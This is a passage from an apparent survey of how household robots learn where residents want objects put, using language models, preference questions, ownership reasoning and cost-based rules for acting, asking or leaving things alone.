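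The type of furniture also affects how well a model of object pairs works. Ramachandruni and Chernova observe that when all the shelves are alike, people care more about which objects stand together than about which shelf they are on. A model based only on pairs therefore loses little by ignoring the shelf. In a room with different kinds of surface, people more often assign objects to particular places, such as toiletries to the table, and such a model cannot learn this.

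Robots often group objects correctly but put them on the wrong shelf. Ramachandruni and Chernova measure this error with two counts. The first is the number of objects that would have to move to match the owner's arrangement exactly. The second is the number that would have to move to put the same objects together as the owner does, on any surface. If a robot puts three mugs where the glasses go and three glasses where the mugs go, the first count is six and the second is zero. In sparsely filled rooms, the second count was lower than the first for every model they tested. The difference disappeared once about eight objects were in place, because by then choosing a group nearly always meant choosing a shelf.

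A robot at home can similarly use the owner's corrections to work out what it got wrong. If the owner moves all the mugs together to another shelf, the grouping was right and the robot needs to learn only the new surface. If the owner takes a single mug out of the group, either the grouping was wrong or that mug is an exception. A robot that treated both corrections as general evidence of poor placement might break up a group the owner was happy with.

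## Writing a household's rules with language models

PEM has little basis for placing the tahini when it arrives. A large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text from very large collections of it, already associates tahini with peanut butter, hummus and bread. It can also describe the household's pattern in a sentence that a resident can read and correct, such as "sandwich ingredients go on the bottom-left shelf".

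### From a few placements to a rule

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic method. A person types in a few placements, and the system lays them out as lines of Python code. The last line is the start of a comment, which the language model completes. For the tahini kitchen, the prompt and its completion might look like this:

```
objects = ["peanut butter", "rye bread", "pickles", "mustard"]
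receptacles = ["bottom-left shelf", "fridge door"]
pick_and_place("peanut butter", "bottom-left shelf")
pick_and_place("rye bread", "bottom-left shelf")
pick_and_place("pickles", "fridge door")
pick_and_place("mustard", "fridge door")
# Summary: Put bread and spreads on the bottom-left shelf
# and pickles and condiments in the fridge door.
```

The model writes everything after "Summary:". A second prompt then gives it this summary, the names of the new objects and an unfinished command to complete, `pick_and_place("tahini",`. The likely answer is the bottom-left shelf. But tahini could also count as a condiment, and four examples are not enough to tell how this household classifies it.

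Wu and colleagues used code because language models train on a lot of it and a program can easily read the answer. The second prompt leaves out the original examples, so the summary has to contain everything the robot needs to know about the household.

The robot also has to apply the rule to real objects. Overhead cameras find the nearest object on the floor, and the robot drives to it and takes a close-up picture. The language model extracts the categories from its summary, here "bread", "spreads", "pickles" and "condiments". CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, then picks the category that best fits the picture. The language model looks up the receptacle for that category. It also uses a second rule, which it wrote from examples in the same way, to choose whether to place the object or toss it.

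Short summaries make recognition easier because a robot that only needs to know that a jar contains a spread does not have to tell tahini from peanut butter. CLIP identified 95.5 per cent of objects correctly when choosing among the two to five categories in a summary, 70.7 per cent when choosing among the names of all ten objects in the scene, and 52.3 per cent when choosing among 65 names.

### How well the summaries worked

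Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 96 written scenarios, divided equally among living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario had two to five receptacles, and each receptacle had two example placements and two test placements. Most scenarios sorted objects by category. Some also used an attribute, such as metal or plastic, or a function, such as winter or summer clothing. The language model was a version of GPT-3.

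| Basis for placing each new object | Accuracy on unseen objects |
|---|---|
| Common sense alone, with no examples | 45.6% |
| The raw examples | 78.5% |
| The most similar example, according to CLIP (no language model) | 83.7% |
| The model's summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Accuracy was almost 13 percentage points higher when the model summarised the examples first than when it used the raw examples. With the raw examples, it tended to choose sensible places that did not match the user's preferences. Wu and colleagues compare this benefit to earlier findings that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. Many current models already do this, so a separate summary may help them less.

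The summaries also lost information. When the model applied them to the same examples it had summarized, it placed only 91.8 per cent of the objects correctly. Sometimes it merged two places, writing "drawers" when the top and bottom drawers held different things. More often it just listed the example objects, which gave it no rule for new objects.

In tests with a physical robot, Wu and colleagues ran eight scenarios three times each, with ten objects per run. The robot put 85.0 per cent of the 240 objects in the right receptacle, taking 15 to 20 seconds for each. The language model chose the right receptacle for every category it received. Failures occurred when the overhead cameras missed an object, CLIP misidentified it, or the robot fumbled it.

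These results provide little evidence about whether a robot can infer rules from how a home is arranged. TidyBot's users state where things go, so every example is deliberate, and the benchmark's examples are designed to follow a sorting rule. A robot in a stocked kitchen has to gather its own examples from what it sees, including misplaced items such as cereal that a child could not put back, and those examples may not follow a simple rule.

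### One jar and several past arrangements

ContextSortLM, which Ramachandruni and Chernova developed alongside PARSEC, starts from observed arrangements instead of stated placements. It works in three steps, illustrated here with an invented history of the tahini kitchen. The bread, peanut butter and crackers were on the bottom-left shelf on two earlier occasions and on the top shelf on a third. The pickles were in the fridge door every time.

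In the first step, a language model writes a separate set of rules for each past arrangement, much as TidyBot does. Two sets assign bread, spreads and snacks to the bottom-left shelf, and the third assigns them to the top shelf. Joining the three sets as they are would give the robot contradictory instructions for the tahini.

In the second step, the language model merges the rules into one record in a format like JSON, which stores information as labelled entries. The record can list several valid places for the same group:

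```
{"bread, spreads and snacks": ["bottom-left shelf", "top shelf"],
 "pickles and condiments": ["fridge door"]}
```

In the third step, the system writes out the current arrangement as commands that the robot might already have carried out. It adds the merged record and leaves the last command for the language model to finish:

```
pick_and_place("rye bread", "bottom-left shelf")
pick_and_place("pickles", "fridge door")
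pick_and_place("tahini",
```

According to the record, a spread can go on either of two shelves. The bread is on the bottom-left one today, so the tahini should go there. If the bread were on the top shelf, the tahini would go there instead, under the same record.

A robot that wrote its rule from only one past arrangement might pick the third and put the tahini on the top shelf, away from the bread. This is overfitting, or treating the details of one example as if they always held. A single prose summary of all three arrangements could instead be too general. For example, "the household keeps food on shelves and condiments in the fridge" is true but does not identify a shelf. Ramachandruni and Chernova attribute such overgeneralisation to language models' tendency to oversimplify when they summarise.

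On PARSEC, ContextSortLM put 59 per cent of objects on the surface the user chose, compared with 53 per cent for an adapted version of APRICOT and 44 per cent for an adapted version of TidyBot. APRICOT normally asks the user questions, but the adapted version wrote a single prose description without asking any. The adapted TidyBot used one randomly chosen past arrangement. The prose description fell furthest behind ContextSortLM in environments with more than one type of surface, such as a fridge, probably because it led the model to crowd similar objects onto one surface. Overfitting does not account for all of TidyBot's low score, because the adapted version also had less evidence and ignored the current arrangement.

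### Keeping the raw record

TidyBot's results suggest that a robot should summarise what it has seen. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, found the opposite for a related task, finding objects in simulated homes. One resident falls ill, recovers and later falls ill again, which changes where that person's things tend to be. For example, a glass usually in the kitchen spends more time on the bedroom nightstand. Nobody tells the robot about the illness.

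In ten simulated households, two methods that relied only on notes a language model revised each night searched the right room first 77 and 76 per cent of the time. A simple rule that checked the rooms where the object had been, starting with the most recent, reached 82 per cent. A language model that read the raw history of sightings reached 85 per cent, and adding written notes to that history made no measurable difference.

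When the illness returned, the methods that kept the history lost about half as much accuracy as they had the first time. The methods that relied only on notes lost about as much as before, probably because the notes didn't mention the illness. This part of the experiment covered only three households, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A week after the first recovery, 426 of the language models' notes placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, but no note mentioned anyone being ill. The models had usually recorded the time of day instead.

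The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. When a robot has seen a glass many times, summarizing those sightings can only lose information. But it has no sightings of the newly bought tahini, so it needs a rule drawn from other objects. A household robot should therefore keep the raw placements and write its rules from them, so that it can rewrite the rules if it later learns that something else mattered. The raw sightings in Wang and Srivastava's experiment took up less than 75 kilobytes a day, so storage is not an obstacle.

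### Working from pictures

Some people care about the angle of a fork or which colours go together on a table. In *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) argue that people struggle to describe such preferences in words, so the robot should infer them from pictures of finished arrangements. They used vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

DegustaBot's prompt includes pictures of tables that one person has set, a picture of the available tableware with a number on each piece, and a picture of an empty table under a labelled grid. The model answers with the numbers of the pieces to use and the grid squares each should cover, so it chooses from fixed options instead of giving an exact position. The system averages several answers to get the final position.

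Newman and colleagues collected 995 table settings from 199 people, who could choose from 25 each of plates, cups, forks, knives and spoons. Given two or four example pictures, GPT-4o, the best model in their earlier tests, chose the same piece as the person only 9 per cent of the time. Without examples, it did so 3.7 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from picking at random within the right type of tableware. The examples helped more with positions, where four of them reduced the error by over a third. The researchers estimate that at least 20 per cent of people would accept about half of the predicted layouts, but this estimate covers only where the pieces are, not which ones the model chose.

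Choosing the exact fork from 25 is a harsh test, because someone who likes blue might be happy with several of them. A tidying robot has an easier job in this respect, since it is already holding the jar and doesn't have to choose an object.

Newer models can infer a shelf's organisation without any history. Kreis and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol in OMAR, their shelf-organising system. A camera on the robot's arm photographs the shelf from several positions, and the model describes each object's contents, packaging and orientation, and whether it is edible. The model then uses these descriptions and the objects' positions to rank places for a new object, each beside something already on the shelf.

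The robot combines this ranking with a check of where the object will fit. Each suggestion's weight falls exponentially with its rank, so three suggestions get weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the top-ranked place is too cramped for the gripper, the robot can use the second.

By photographing each shelf from several angles, OMAR mapped 80 per cent of the objects on simulated shelves where objects stood behind one another, while an earlier method that used one picture mapped 29 per cent. OMAR's placements scored 63 per cent for how well the object matched its neighbours, compared with 53 per cent for a robot that considered only whether the object would fit.

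That gain is modest. The score comes from a formula that compares contents, packaging, edibility and orientation, and no resident judged the results. The researchers also generated the shelves by grouping objects of the same category, so the test shows that a current model can recognise a sensible order, but not one person's unusual order.

### Training the planner instead

Researchers can also teach a robot a household's preferences by training the language model itself. *LLM-Personalize* (Han, McInroe and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 to plan how to tidy simulated homes. The planner has to explore the rooms, find misplaced objects and write commands to move them.

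Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates example plans written by a program that knows where every object belongs. Each plan either explores a room or moves one object, so it is easy to mark as right or wrong. In the second, the model tries tidying by itself, and the researchers train it further on only the plans that put an object in a correct place. They repeat this stage once.

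The success rate is the net number of objects put right, divided by the number that were out of place at the start. It is negative if the robot misplaces more objects than it puts right. Before training, the planner scored between −30 and −4 per cent on test tasks in the four homes. After both rounds of the second stage, it scored between 20 and 43 per cent. Some of this gain came from learning to write commands that the robot could execute, rather than learning anyone's preferences.

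The preferences came from Housekeep, a benchmark that takes its correct places from a pool of human annotators rather than from a particular household. Han and colleagues therefore showed that training can teach a planner a fixed set of correct places, though this set was closer to a commonsense prior. Using the method in a real home would require someone to mark many of the robot's placements as right or wrong. A resident would also find the trained planner as hard to inspect as NeatNet's preference vector.

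### Signs that the rules are wrong

Ramachandruni and Chernova found that ContextSortLM sometimes grouped dissimilar objects in crowded rooms because it relied too heavily on its merged record and too little on the current arrangement. A robot might, for example, put the tahini among cleaning cloths even though other jars are in plain view. ConSOR, which uses only the current arrangement, performed comparatively well with full shelves. The researchers suggest using a language model to filter the past arrangements and a trained model to resolve conflicts between those and the current arrangement.

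A second sign is an odd place that appears in the record after a single sighting. If someone absent-mindedly leaves a coffee mug in the fridge, ContextSortLM may add the fridge to the places where mugs belong. It handles flexible preferences by listing more than one place for an object, but the list doesn't distinguish a second acceptable place from a mistake.

Counting how often the mug appears in each place would help the robot distinguish a second acceptable place from a mistake. Suppose someone with two acceptable places uses the second 30 per cent of the time, while someone with only one leaves the mug in the wrong place 5 per cent of the time. If the mug was in the fridge in one of five past arrangements, the evidence slightly favours a real second place, by 1.8 to 1. If it was there in one of twenty, the evidence favours a mistake by about 55 to 1. Five arrangements, the number ContextSortLM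 had for each user in PARSEC, are too few to decide by counting alone, so the robot would also have to use the fact that almost nobody stores mugs in a fridge.

But a language model's common sense can override a household's unusual habit. A household that deliberately keeps its flour in the fridge may get a rule that sends all baking ingredients to the cupboard. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from TidyBot, whose language model made some sensible but wrong placements when it worked from raw examples.

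Collin and Ayub tested ContextSortLM, using the open language model Llama 3.3, on simulated people with unusual but consistent habits. It made the right decision for only 22 per cent of objects for people who used only surfaces within easy reach, and for 26 per cent for people who arranged things in repeating patterns. It scored about the same, 25 per cent, for people who sorted objects by category, so the model's common sense is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. The rooms were also large, and the method was poor at recognising objects it should have left unplaced.

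A robot can look for habits that its rules leave out by applying the rules to the arrangements they were written from. If the rules place the flour in the cupboard although it was in the fridge all five times, the language model has missed that habit, and the robot can add the flour as an exception. This check takes little effort and needs no help from the household. It does not detect the error with the mug, because a rule that allows mugs in the fridge fits the past arrangements perfectly.

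### Rules that a resident can read

A resident can catch some of these mistakes by reading the rules. Fashae and colleagues argue that people want a robot's behaviour explained in human terms, especially in personal spaces. A written rule can specify the shelf where an object belongs, while their four weights can show only general preferences, such as valuing convenience.

In TidyBot, the written rule also determines what the robot does, because the second prompt contains the summary and none of the examples. If a resident changes "fridge door" to "top shelf", the robot will put the pickles on the top shelf. An explanation written after the decision would not give the resident that control. On the benchmark, replacing the model's summaries with ones written by a person reduced the error rate from 8.8 to 2.5 per cent, which suggests how much corrections might help.

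A system that also reads the raw history gives residents less control, because a corrected rule may conflict with months of old sightings. A robot's own updates can also delete corrections. When Wang and Srivastava gave one of their methods the reason a resident's things were about to move, it correctly predicted where they would go. But in seven of eight runs, a later nightly update deleted the reason from its notes. The robot should store a resident's corrections where its updates cannot overwrite them.

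*CarryOn* (2026) presents a robot that keeps its memory in plain text files, one for each user and another describing each place in the home. The planner is instructed to apply only the preferences of the person making a request, and the language model is instructed not to record passing wishes, such as wanting no salt today. In a shared home, separate user files help the robot avoid mistaking one tenant's habit for a household norm.

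In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model holds a short conversation with the user and then writes a numbered list of rules. The prompt calls for clear directives and includes "Always serve drinks cold, never hot" as an example. Such rules are easy to check, but they could turn a flexible preference into a strict one. The rules for the tahini kitchen, for example, should allow either shelf as long as the jar is near the bread.

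A robot may still behave incorrectly when its rules are correct. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested current models as controllers of a simulated household robot and gave them the household's rules. The models tended to do worse when they had to fulfil a request within such rules or safety constraints. A resident who has approved the list of rules therefore still needs to check the shelves occasionally.

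### Delay, cost and privacy

In Collin and Ayub's tests, ContextSortLM took about 5 seconds per case on PARSEC and 20 seconds on their larger simulated rooms, while PEM took less than a thousandth of a second. Five seconds hardly matters for one jar, since TidyBot needed at least 15 seconds to pick up an object and put it away. But the delay and the fees add up if the robot queries a remote model for every object in a messy house. It can reduce both by writing the rules once and applying them locally, or by using a small model like PEM for the easy cases. Collin and Ayub's combined system does the latter, and sent 23 per cent of objects to the language model on PARSEC and 57 per cent in the larger rooms.

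Privacy depends on what data the robot sends out of the home. DegustaBot and OMAR send pictures to a company's model, and a picture of a kitchen shelf may also show a prescription, a letter or a child. TidyBot's language model receives only text, so a robot that recognises objects on its own hardware could send only a list of object names. This reveals less, but a list of what is in a bathroom cabinet can still be very personal.

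The household could avoid sending anything out by running the language model at home. For their larger rooms, Collin and Ayub ran Llama 3.3 on their own equipment, which required two H100 processors built for data centres. Wang and Srivastava used Qwen3.8-27B, which has well under half as many parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. A model of that size is more realistic for a home, and the robot could run it overnight, when a slow response matters less.

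## Deciding what to move, what to leave and when to ask

A robot with the rule "sandwich ingredients go on the bottom-left shelf" can work out where the tahini goes, but it still has to decide what to do about the honey by the kettle. Someone may have forgotten to put it away, or may keep it there for tea. The robot can move the honey, leave it or ask, and any of these can be a mistake.

### Finding what is out of place

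*TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that tidies rooms it has never seen, without being told where things go. It explores a room, classifies each object as in or out of place, picks up the misplaced ones and looks for a more usual surface to put each one on.

The researchers trained the classifier in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. They used the designers' default layouts as examples of objects in place. To create examples of misplaced objects, they dropped things at random spots or pushed them in random directions, producing 8,000 untidy rooms for training.

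They built three versions of the classifier. The first uses the camera image. The second turns an object's surroundings into sentences such as "The alarm clock is on the sofa" and uses BERT, an older language model, to classify whether the description is plausible. The third combines the two. The researchers scored each version by average precision, which is 100 for a detector that finds every misplaced object and raises no false alarms. The image version scored 37, the language version 17 and the combination 39. When the language version was given the exact name and position of every object, it scored 85, so most of its errors came from poor recognition of what was in the room.

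That figure of 85 depends on how the simulator defines "out of place". Every object is either in its default position or somewhere the researchers threw it. In real homes, people also put objects in odd places on purpose, such as flour in the fridge. The classifier has no examples of such placements and can only compare an object's position with what is usual, so it will tend to flag the flour as out of place.

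Suppose that each evening a home has ten misplaced objects and five that the owner keeps in unusual places on purpose, and the detector flags 80 per cent of each. It flags eight misplaced objects and four deliberately placed ones, so a third of the objects it flags should be left alone. The deliberately placed objects are the same from day to day, unlike the misplaced ones, so the robot would move the flour to the cupboard nearly every evening and the owner would move it back.

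A robot can use a household's history to learn which unusual placements are normal for that home. If the flour was in the fridge in every past arrangement, the robot should leave it there. On its first day the robot has no history, so an unusual placement is a better reason to ask than to move the item.

The owner can also correct the detector in words. In three test rooms with an alarm clock on a desk, Sarch and colleagues' classifier initially put the chance that the clock was out of place at 8 to 12 per cent. After brief further training on a sentence that marked desks as the wrong place for alarm clocks, the estimate rose to 62 to 76 per cent. The owner can use the same method to mark an unusual place as correct, but has to think to mention it.

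Human judges preferred the robot's placements to the untidy positions 92 per cent of the time, but to the designers' original positions only 34 per cent of the time. They preferred the robot's placements to those of a simple rule, which put each object on the most common surface for its kind, 54 per cent of the time, so the more elaborate method added little. The researchers acknowledge that random mess may not resemble the mess people make. A remote control that a simulator has moved to a random spot is probably easier to recognise as misplaced than a mug somebody left on the nearest worktop.

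### Leaving an object unplaced

A robot may also be holding something that does not belong in the room. Collin and Ayub built their APOR benchmark partly to test whether a robot recognises such objects. They wrote ten profiles of how people organise, including one person who fills every surface and another who keeps most things out of the room. An open language model simulated three users for each profile and arranged five rooms for each user, six times per room, which produced 150 environments and 900 arrangements.

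About half of the available objects suit the room, and the rest come from the whole catalogue. When the simulated user left an object unplaced, the correct answer is "unplaced". The number of unplaced objects is partly artificial, because the researchers kept a random 40 per cent of those the language model had left unplaced and discarded the rest.

"Unplaced" in APOR means that this user would not put the object in this room, not that the robot is unsure. A home robot needs to distinguish the two cases because it should carry a frying pan from the bathroom to the kitchen, but needs more evidence before choosing between two plausible shelves for a jar.

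APOLLO, Collin and Ayub's combination of PEM and a language model, starts with PEM's probability for each surface. If the top two are less than 0.05 apart, it passes the object to the language model, which uses ContextSortLM's prompts. Suppose PEM gives the tahini a probability of 0.41 for the bottom-left shelf and 0.38 for the fridge door. The gap is only 0.03, so the language model chooses where it goes. If the probabilities were 0.46 and 0.33, APOLLO would keep PEM's choice. The 57 per cent of APOR objects that went to the language model were therefore those for which PEM's top two probabilities were nearly equal.

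| Method | All objects | Objects with a place in the room | Objects to leave unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| PEM alone | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| ContextSortLM | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Leaving everything unplaced | about 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

Collin and Ayub do not report the last row, but it follows from their data. The share of objects to leave unplaced ranges from 3 to 72 per cent across the ten profiles and averages 30 per cent. A robot that never put anything away would therefore score about 0.30 overall, which is better than ContextSortLM and only nine points below APOLLO. APOLLO's lead over doing nothing is ten points or less for nine of the ten profiles. The exception is the person who fills every surface, for whom APOLLO scores 0.28 and doing nothing scores 0.03.

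Consulting the language model made APOLLO better than PEM at placing objects but worse at identifying which ones to leave unplaced, because the language model tends to assign a place to every object. In the most complex third of the rooms, APOLLO's accuracy on objects that should be left unplaced fell to 0.38, and its overall score of 0.33 was slightly below PEM's 0.34.

The overall score weights both kinds of mistake equally, although they are not equally bad in a home. A jar that the robot wrongly leaves on the table is still in plain view, while one that it puts in the wrong cupboard may be hard to find.

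Misplaced objects already in the room had little effect on accuracy. With one of five objects on the wrong surface, APOLLO's overall accuracy fell from 32.7 to 32.4 per cent, and with two of ten it fell from 35.9 to 35.4 per cent. ContextSortLM's accuracy rose slightly in the first case and fell from 24.3 to 22.9 per cent in the second. As with PEM, this stability does not prove that the methods are robust. The test also scores only the objects still waiting to be put away, so a robot does not have to notice the misplaced ones.

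### Choosing a question

A language model's guess about a person's preference is a poor substitute for asking them. *Inferring the Unspoken* tested how much models gain from being told a preference. Researchers gave them three demonstrations of a person's behaviour and an incomplete instruction, then counted the actions that had to be added, removed or replaced to correct each plan. For preferences about storage and handling, Gemini-3.1-Pro's plans needed an average of 4.3 corrections when it had to infer and state the preference before planning, but only 0.16 when the researchers supplied the preference. One good answer from the household could therefore remove most of the error.

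The difficulty is choosing what to ask. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, developed a method for a robot that puts groceries in a fridge after seeing two demonstrations. A language model writes five candidate preferences that all fit the demonstrations, and the robot treats them as equally likely. For every pair of candidates, the model also writes two yes-or-no questions, which gives 20 in total. The robot then picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most:

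$$q^*=\arg\max_q\Big(H[P(\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_o\,H[P(\theta\mid q,o)]\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a candidate preference, $o$ is the answer, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

In the tahini kitchen, five equally likely candidate preferences give 2.32 bits of uncertainty. If opened jars go in the fridge under two of them but not the other three, asking "Do you keep opened jars in the fridge?" leaves either two or three candidates. The remaining uncertainty averages 1.35 bits, so the answer provides 0.97 bits of information. A question that singles out one candidate from the other four provides 0.72 bits, and one with the same answer under every candidate provides none. These figures assume that each candidate implies a definite answer. APRICOT estimates the answers by having a language model play a user with each preference.

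Before each question, the robot checks whether it needs to ask. It makes a plan for each candidate and scores every plan by the share of its placements that fit each candidate. It stops asking once some plan scores, on average, within seven percentage points of the best available. If the tahini belongs on the bottom-left shelf under all five candidates, the robot puts it there without asking which candidate is right, because the answer would not change the placement.

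Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 cases with a language model playing the user. The question counts in the two middle rows below are calculated from the percentage savings the researchers report.

| Method | Correct preference | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the demonstrations without asking | 35% | 0 |
| Let a language model run the whole conversation | 39% | about 7.7 |
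| Write candidates first, then let a language model ask | 43% | about 4.0 |
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

APRICOT got the preference wrong in 42 per cent of cases, even though the simulated user always answered from a fixed preference and never got tired of questions. The method assumes that one of its five candidate preferences leads to the right plan. If flatmates divide the fridge by who bought the food, and no candidate includes that rule, choosing among the candidates will not reveal it. An open question such as "Is there some other rule I'm missing?" might uncover it. Wang and colleagues suggest adding candidates during the conversation.

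### Choosing the moment

Hu and colleagues' EgoAsk focuses on when to ask. The user wears smart glasses that let the robot see what they see. When the user handles an object, a language model lists facts about it that the robot might need for future tasks and removes any the user has already explained. It then scores each remaining fact from 0 to 2 for both relevance to the current activity and usefulness later. The system multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest product, or waits if every product is zero. To someone drinking from a cup, it might ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" If the user skips a question, the system postpones it.

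Each of the 18 participants in the study put away three boxes of five objects. With one box they decided for themselves what to teach the robot, with another they answered its questions afterwards, and with the third they used EgoAsk while tidying. They rated how burdensome each method was from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

| Measure | User decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | EgoAsk |
|---|---|---|---|
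| Keeping track of what the robot still lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The evidence that EgoAsk interrupted people more is weak, because the test across all three methods was not statistically significant. In interviews, one participant described already handling other objects while the system was still asking about the first. Another wanted immediate questions only about things whose place varies. A third heard the robot say "Okay, I've remembered it" and did not know what it had remembered. A reply such as "I'll keep opened jars in the fridge door" would have let that person catch a mistake.

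The participants were 19 to 33 years old and tidied the researchers' objects in a laboratory. Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the robot's knowledge was accurate, so the study offers evidence about how people experience the questions, but not about whether the objects end up in better places.

### Whether a question is worth the interruption

The choice between acting and asking can be put as a simple rule. Let $p$ be the chance that the robot's best guess is wrong, $C_{\text{error}}$ the cost of that mistake and $C_{\text{ask}}$ the cost of interrupting someone. If an answer would settle the matter, the robot should ask when

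$$p\times C_{\text{error}}>C_{\text{ask}}$$

The example below uses invented figures for the minutes a resident would lose. The robot is fairly unsure where the tahini belongs but almost certain that an asthma inhaler on a bedside table belongs in the bathroom cabinet.

| Object | Chance of error | Cost of error | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
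| Tahini | 0.40 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Put it away |
| Inhaler | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 1.5 | Ask |

The robot should move the jar and ask about the inhaler, even though it is less sure where the jar belongs, because a misplaced jar would take two minutes to find and a misplaced inhaler could put someone in danger. Even if the robot were 99 per cent certain about the inhaler, the expected loss from moving it would be 10 minutes, so it should still ask.

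This calculation leaves out the benefit of an answer for later decisions. If the answer about the tahini also settles where the next nine jars go, and the robot would otherwise make the same uncertain guess each time, asking saves about 8 minutes in exchange for 1.5. EgoAsk's usefulness score partly accounts for this later benefit, but APRICOT's stopping rule is based only on the groceries at hand. Timing also matters, because a robot that saves its questions until someone is unpacking the shopping will annoy people less than one that interrupts dinner.

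The robot should also consider doing nothing. An inhaler on a bedside table is hardly untidy, so leaving it might cause half a minute's worth of annoyance, less than a question would. A jar left in the shopping bag is more of a nuisance. The robot can compare the expected annoyance from moving an object, asking about it and leaving it, then choose the option with the least.

All of this depends on an accurate estimate of $p$. APOLLO's gap can't serve as that estimate, because a gap of 0.05 does not show how often the model is wrong. A single threshold also treats the jar and the inhaler the same way.

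### Ownership and things not to touch

How much harm a mistake does often depends on who owns the object, and an arrangement is poor evidence of ownership. It also shows little sign of a rule against touching something while people obey that rule. If a diary lies undisturbed in a drawer, the other residents may be respecting its owner's privacy, or they may never have had a reason to open the drawer. This is the same problem as with the far-away vase, except that the robot would also have to open the drawer to see the diary.

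Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, gave a robot explicit rules about ownership. Each rule forbids an action under some condition, for example:

```
forbid trash if ownedBy any
```

The robot learns such rules from direct instructions and from individual corrections. For example, if it reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!", it learns that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must not pick up this mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The robot can also use a rule to infer ownership. If it has a rule against throwing away owned objects and someone stops it from discarding a can, it judges it more likely that the can belongs to someone. It also stores exceptions, such as permission to handle all of Blake's things apart from a favourite pencil.

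In a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners, the researchers told a robot the correct permissions for a quarter of the blocks. The rules it learned then gave the right permission 79 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for assuming everything was allowed. When the robot had to throw away every block it was permitted to, learning from corrections as it went, it made about six mistakes instead of 15.

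Two features of this design would be risky in a home. First, the robot treats any action as allowed unless it knows of a rule against it. Second, it uses a single threshold of certainty for obeying its rules. If the threshold is 80 per cent and the robot is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to someone, it will throw the wallet away. Under the cost rule above, even a small chance that the wallet has an owner should stop it. In Tan and colleagues' demonstration, the robot refused a second person's request to discard the first person's object, then complied once the second person claimed to own it. A robot in a shared flat should check such a claim with the supposed previous owner before doing anything irreversible.

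Later work has focused on who owns what. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) uses records of who handles each object. Repeated direct use, such as drinking from a bottle, counts for more than holding it, and being near it is not enough. A language model then labels the object as owned by a particular person, shared or unknown. When tested on a synthetic day in an office, the system answered every question about ownership correctly, but only a third of them without the handling records. This suggests that where things lie at a single moment reveals little about who owns them.

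A robot that judges ownership by who handles an object can also be wrong, because people borrow things. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child using a parent's computer. The paper's system, COIN, uses a language model to score each resident as a possible owner, based on the object's history of use, nearby and similar-looking objects, and each resident's role and occupation.

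COIN then uses conformal prediction, which sets a cut-off from examples with known answers, to decide whether the scores are reliable enough to act on. If at least one true owner scored 0.6 or more in 80 per cent of these examples, the robot lists everyone who scores at least 0.6 as a plausible owner. When Mary scores 0.70 for a cup and Tom 0.65, both are on the list, so the robot asks. The list will include a true owner at least 80 per cent of the time if the new objects resemble the examples. COIN's formula guarantees only one owner of a shared object, although Hashimoto and colleagues state that the list will include all of them.

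In a simulated home with three residents and 34 objects, COIN identified the exact set of owners 98.8 per cent of the time. It could ask up to 34 questions, and that figure includes what it learned from the answers. In the run the paper illustrates, it was still refining its estimates after ten questions. It also wrongly attributed Tom's cup to Mary, because its guesses about related objects had reinforced one another.

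Knowing who owns an object is not always enough to decide whether to move it. Someone may keep their tablets by the kettle as a reminder to take them, or on a high shelf away from a child, and moving them can do harm in either case. Sentimental objects are hard to recognise because their value is not visible. Tan and colleagues contrast an empty soda can with a cherished photograph, but a child's first drawing may look like waste paper. The robot also cannot tell from location alone whether an object is precious, because some people display the things they love and others keep treasured letters at the back of a wardrobe.

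For these objects, asking once, on the first day, makes more sense than inferring. The household could name the drawers that the robot must not open and the people whose medicines it must not move, and forbid it to throw away paper or photographs without permission. These limits should be fixed, because a model will sometimes make a wrong prediction about a drawer with high confidence.

### Leaving things alone by default

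There is a good case for having robots leave objects where they are by default everywhere. Somebody put most of those objects there, and people usually remember roughly where they left something, which no longer helps them find it once a robot has moved it. A robot that leaves an object in place can also still move it later.

The case can be made precise. Suppose a correct move saves a resident $b$ minutes and a wrong one costs $c$. Moving the object is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above

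$$\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong move does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the robot has to be right at least two times in three to avoid doing more harm than good. APOLLO put 61 per cent of objects on the right surface in PARSEC, whose arrangements came from real people, so a robot with that accuracy should not act on every prediction. It should act only on those with at least a two-in-three chance of being right.

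However, a robot that only preserves the status quo does not tidy. Leaving everything unplaced still scores about 0.30 on APOR. Penalties on changing the environment have the same weakness, as does the status quo bias that Shah describes. A robot that never moves anything also gets no corrections, so it learns nothing.

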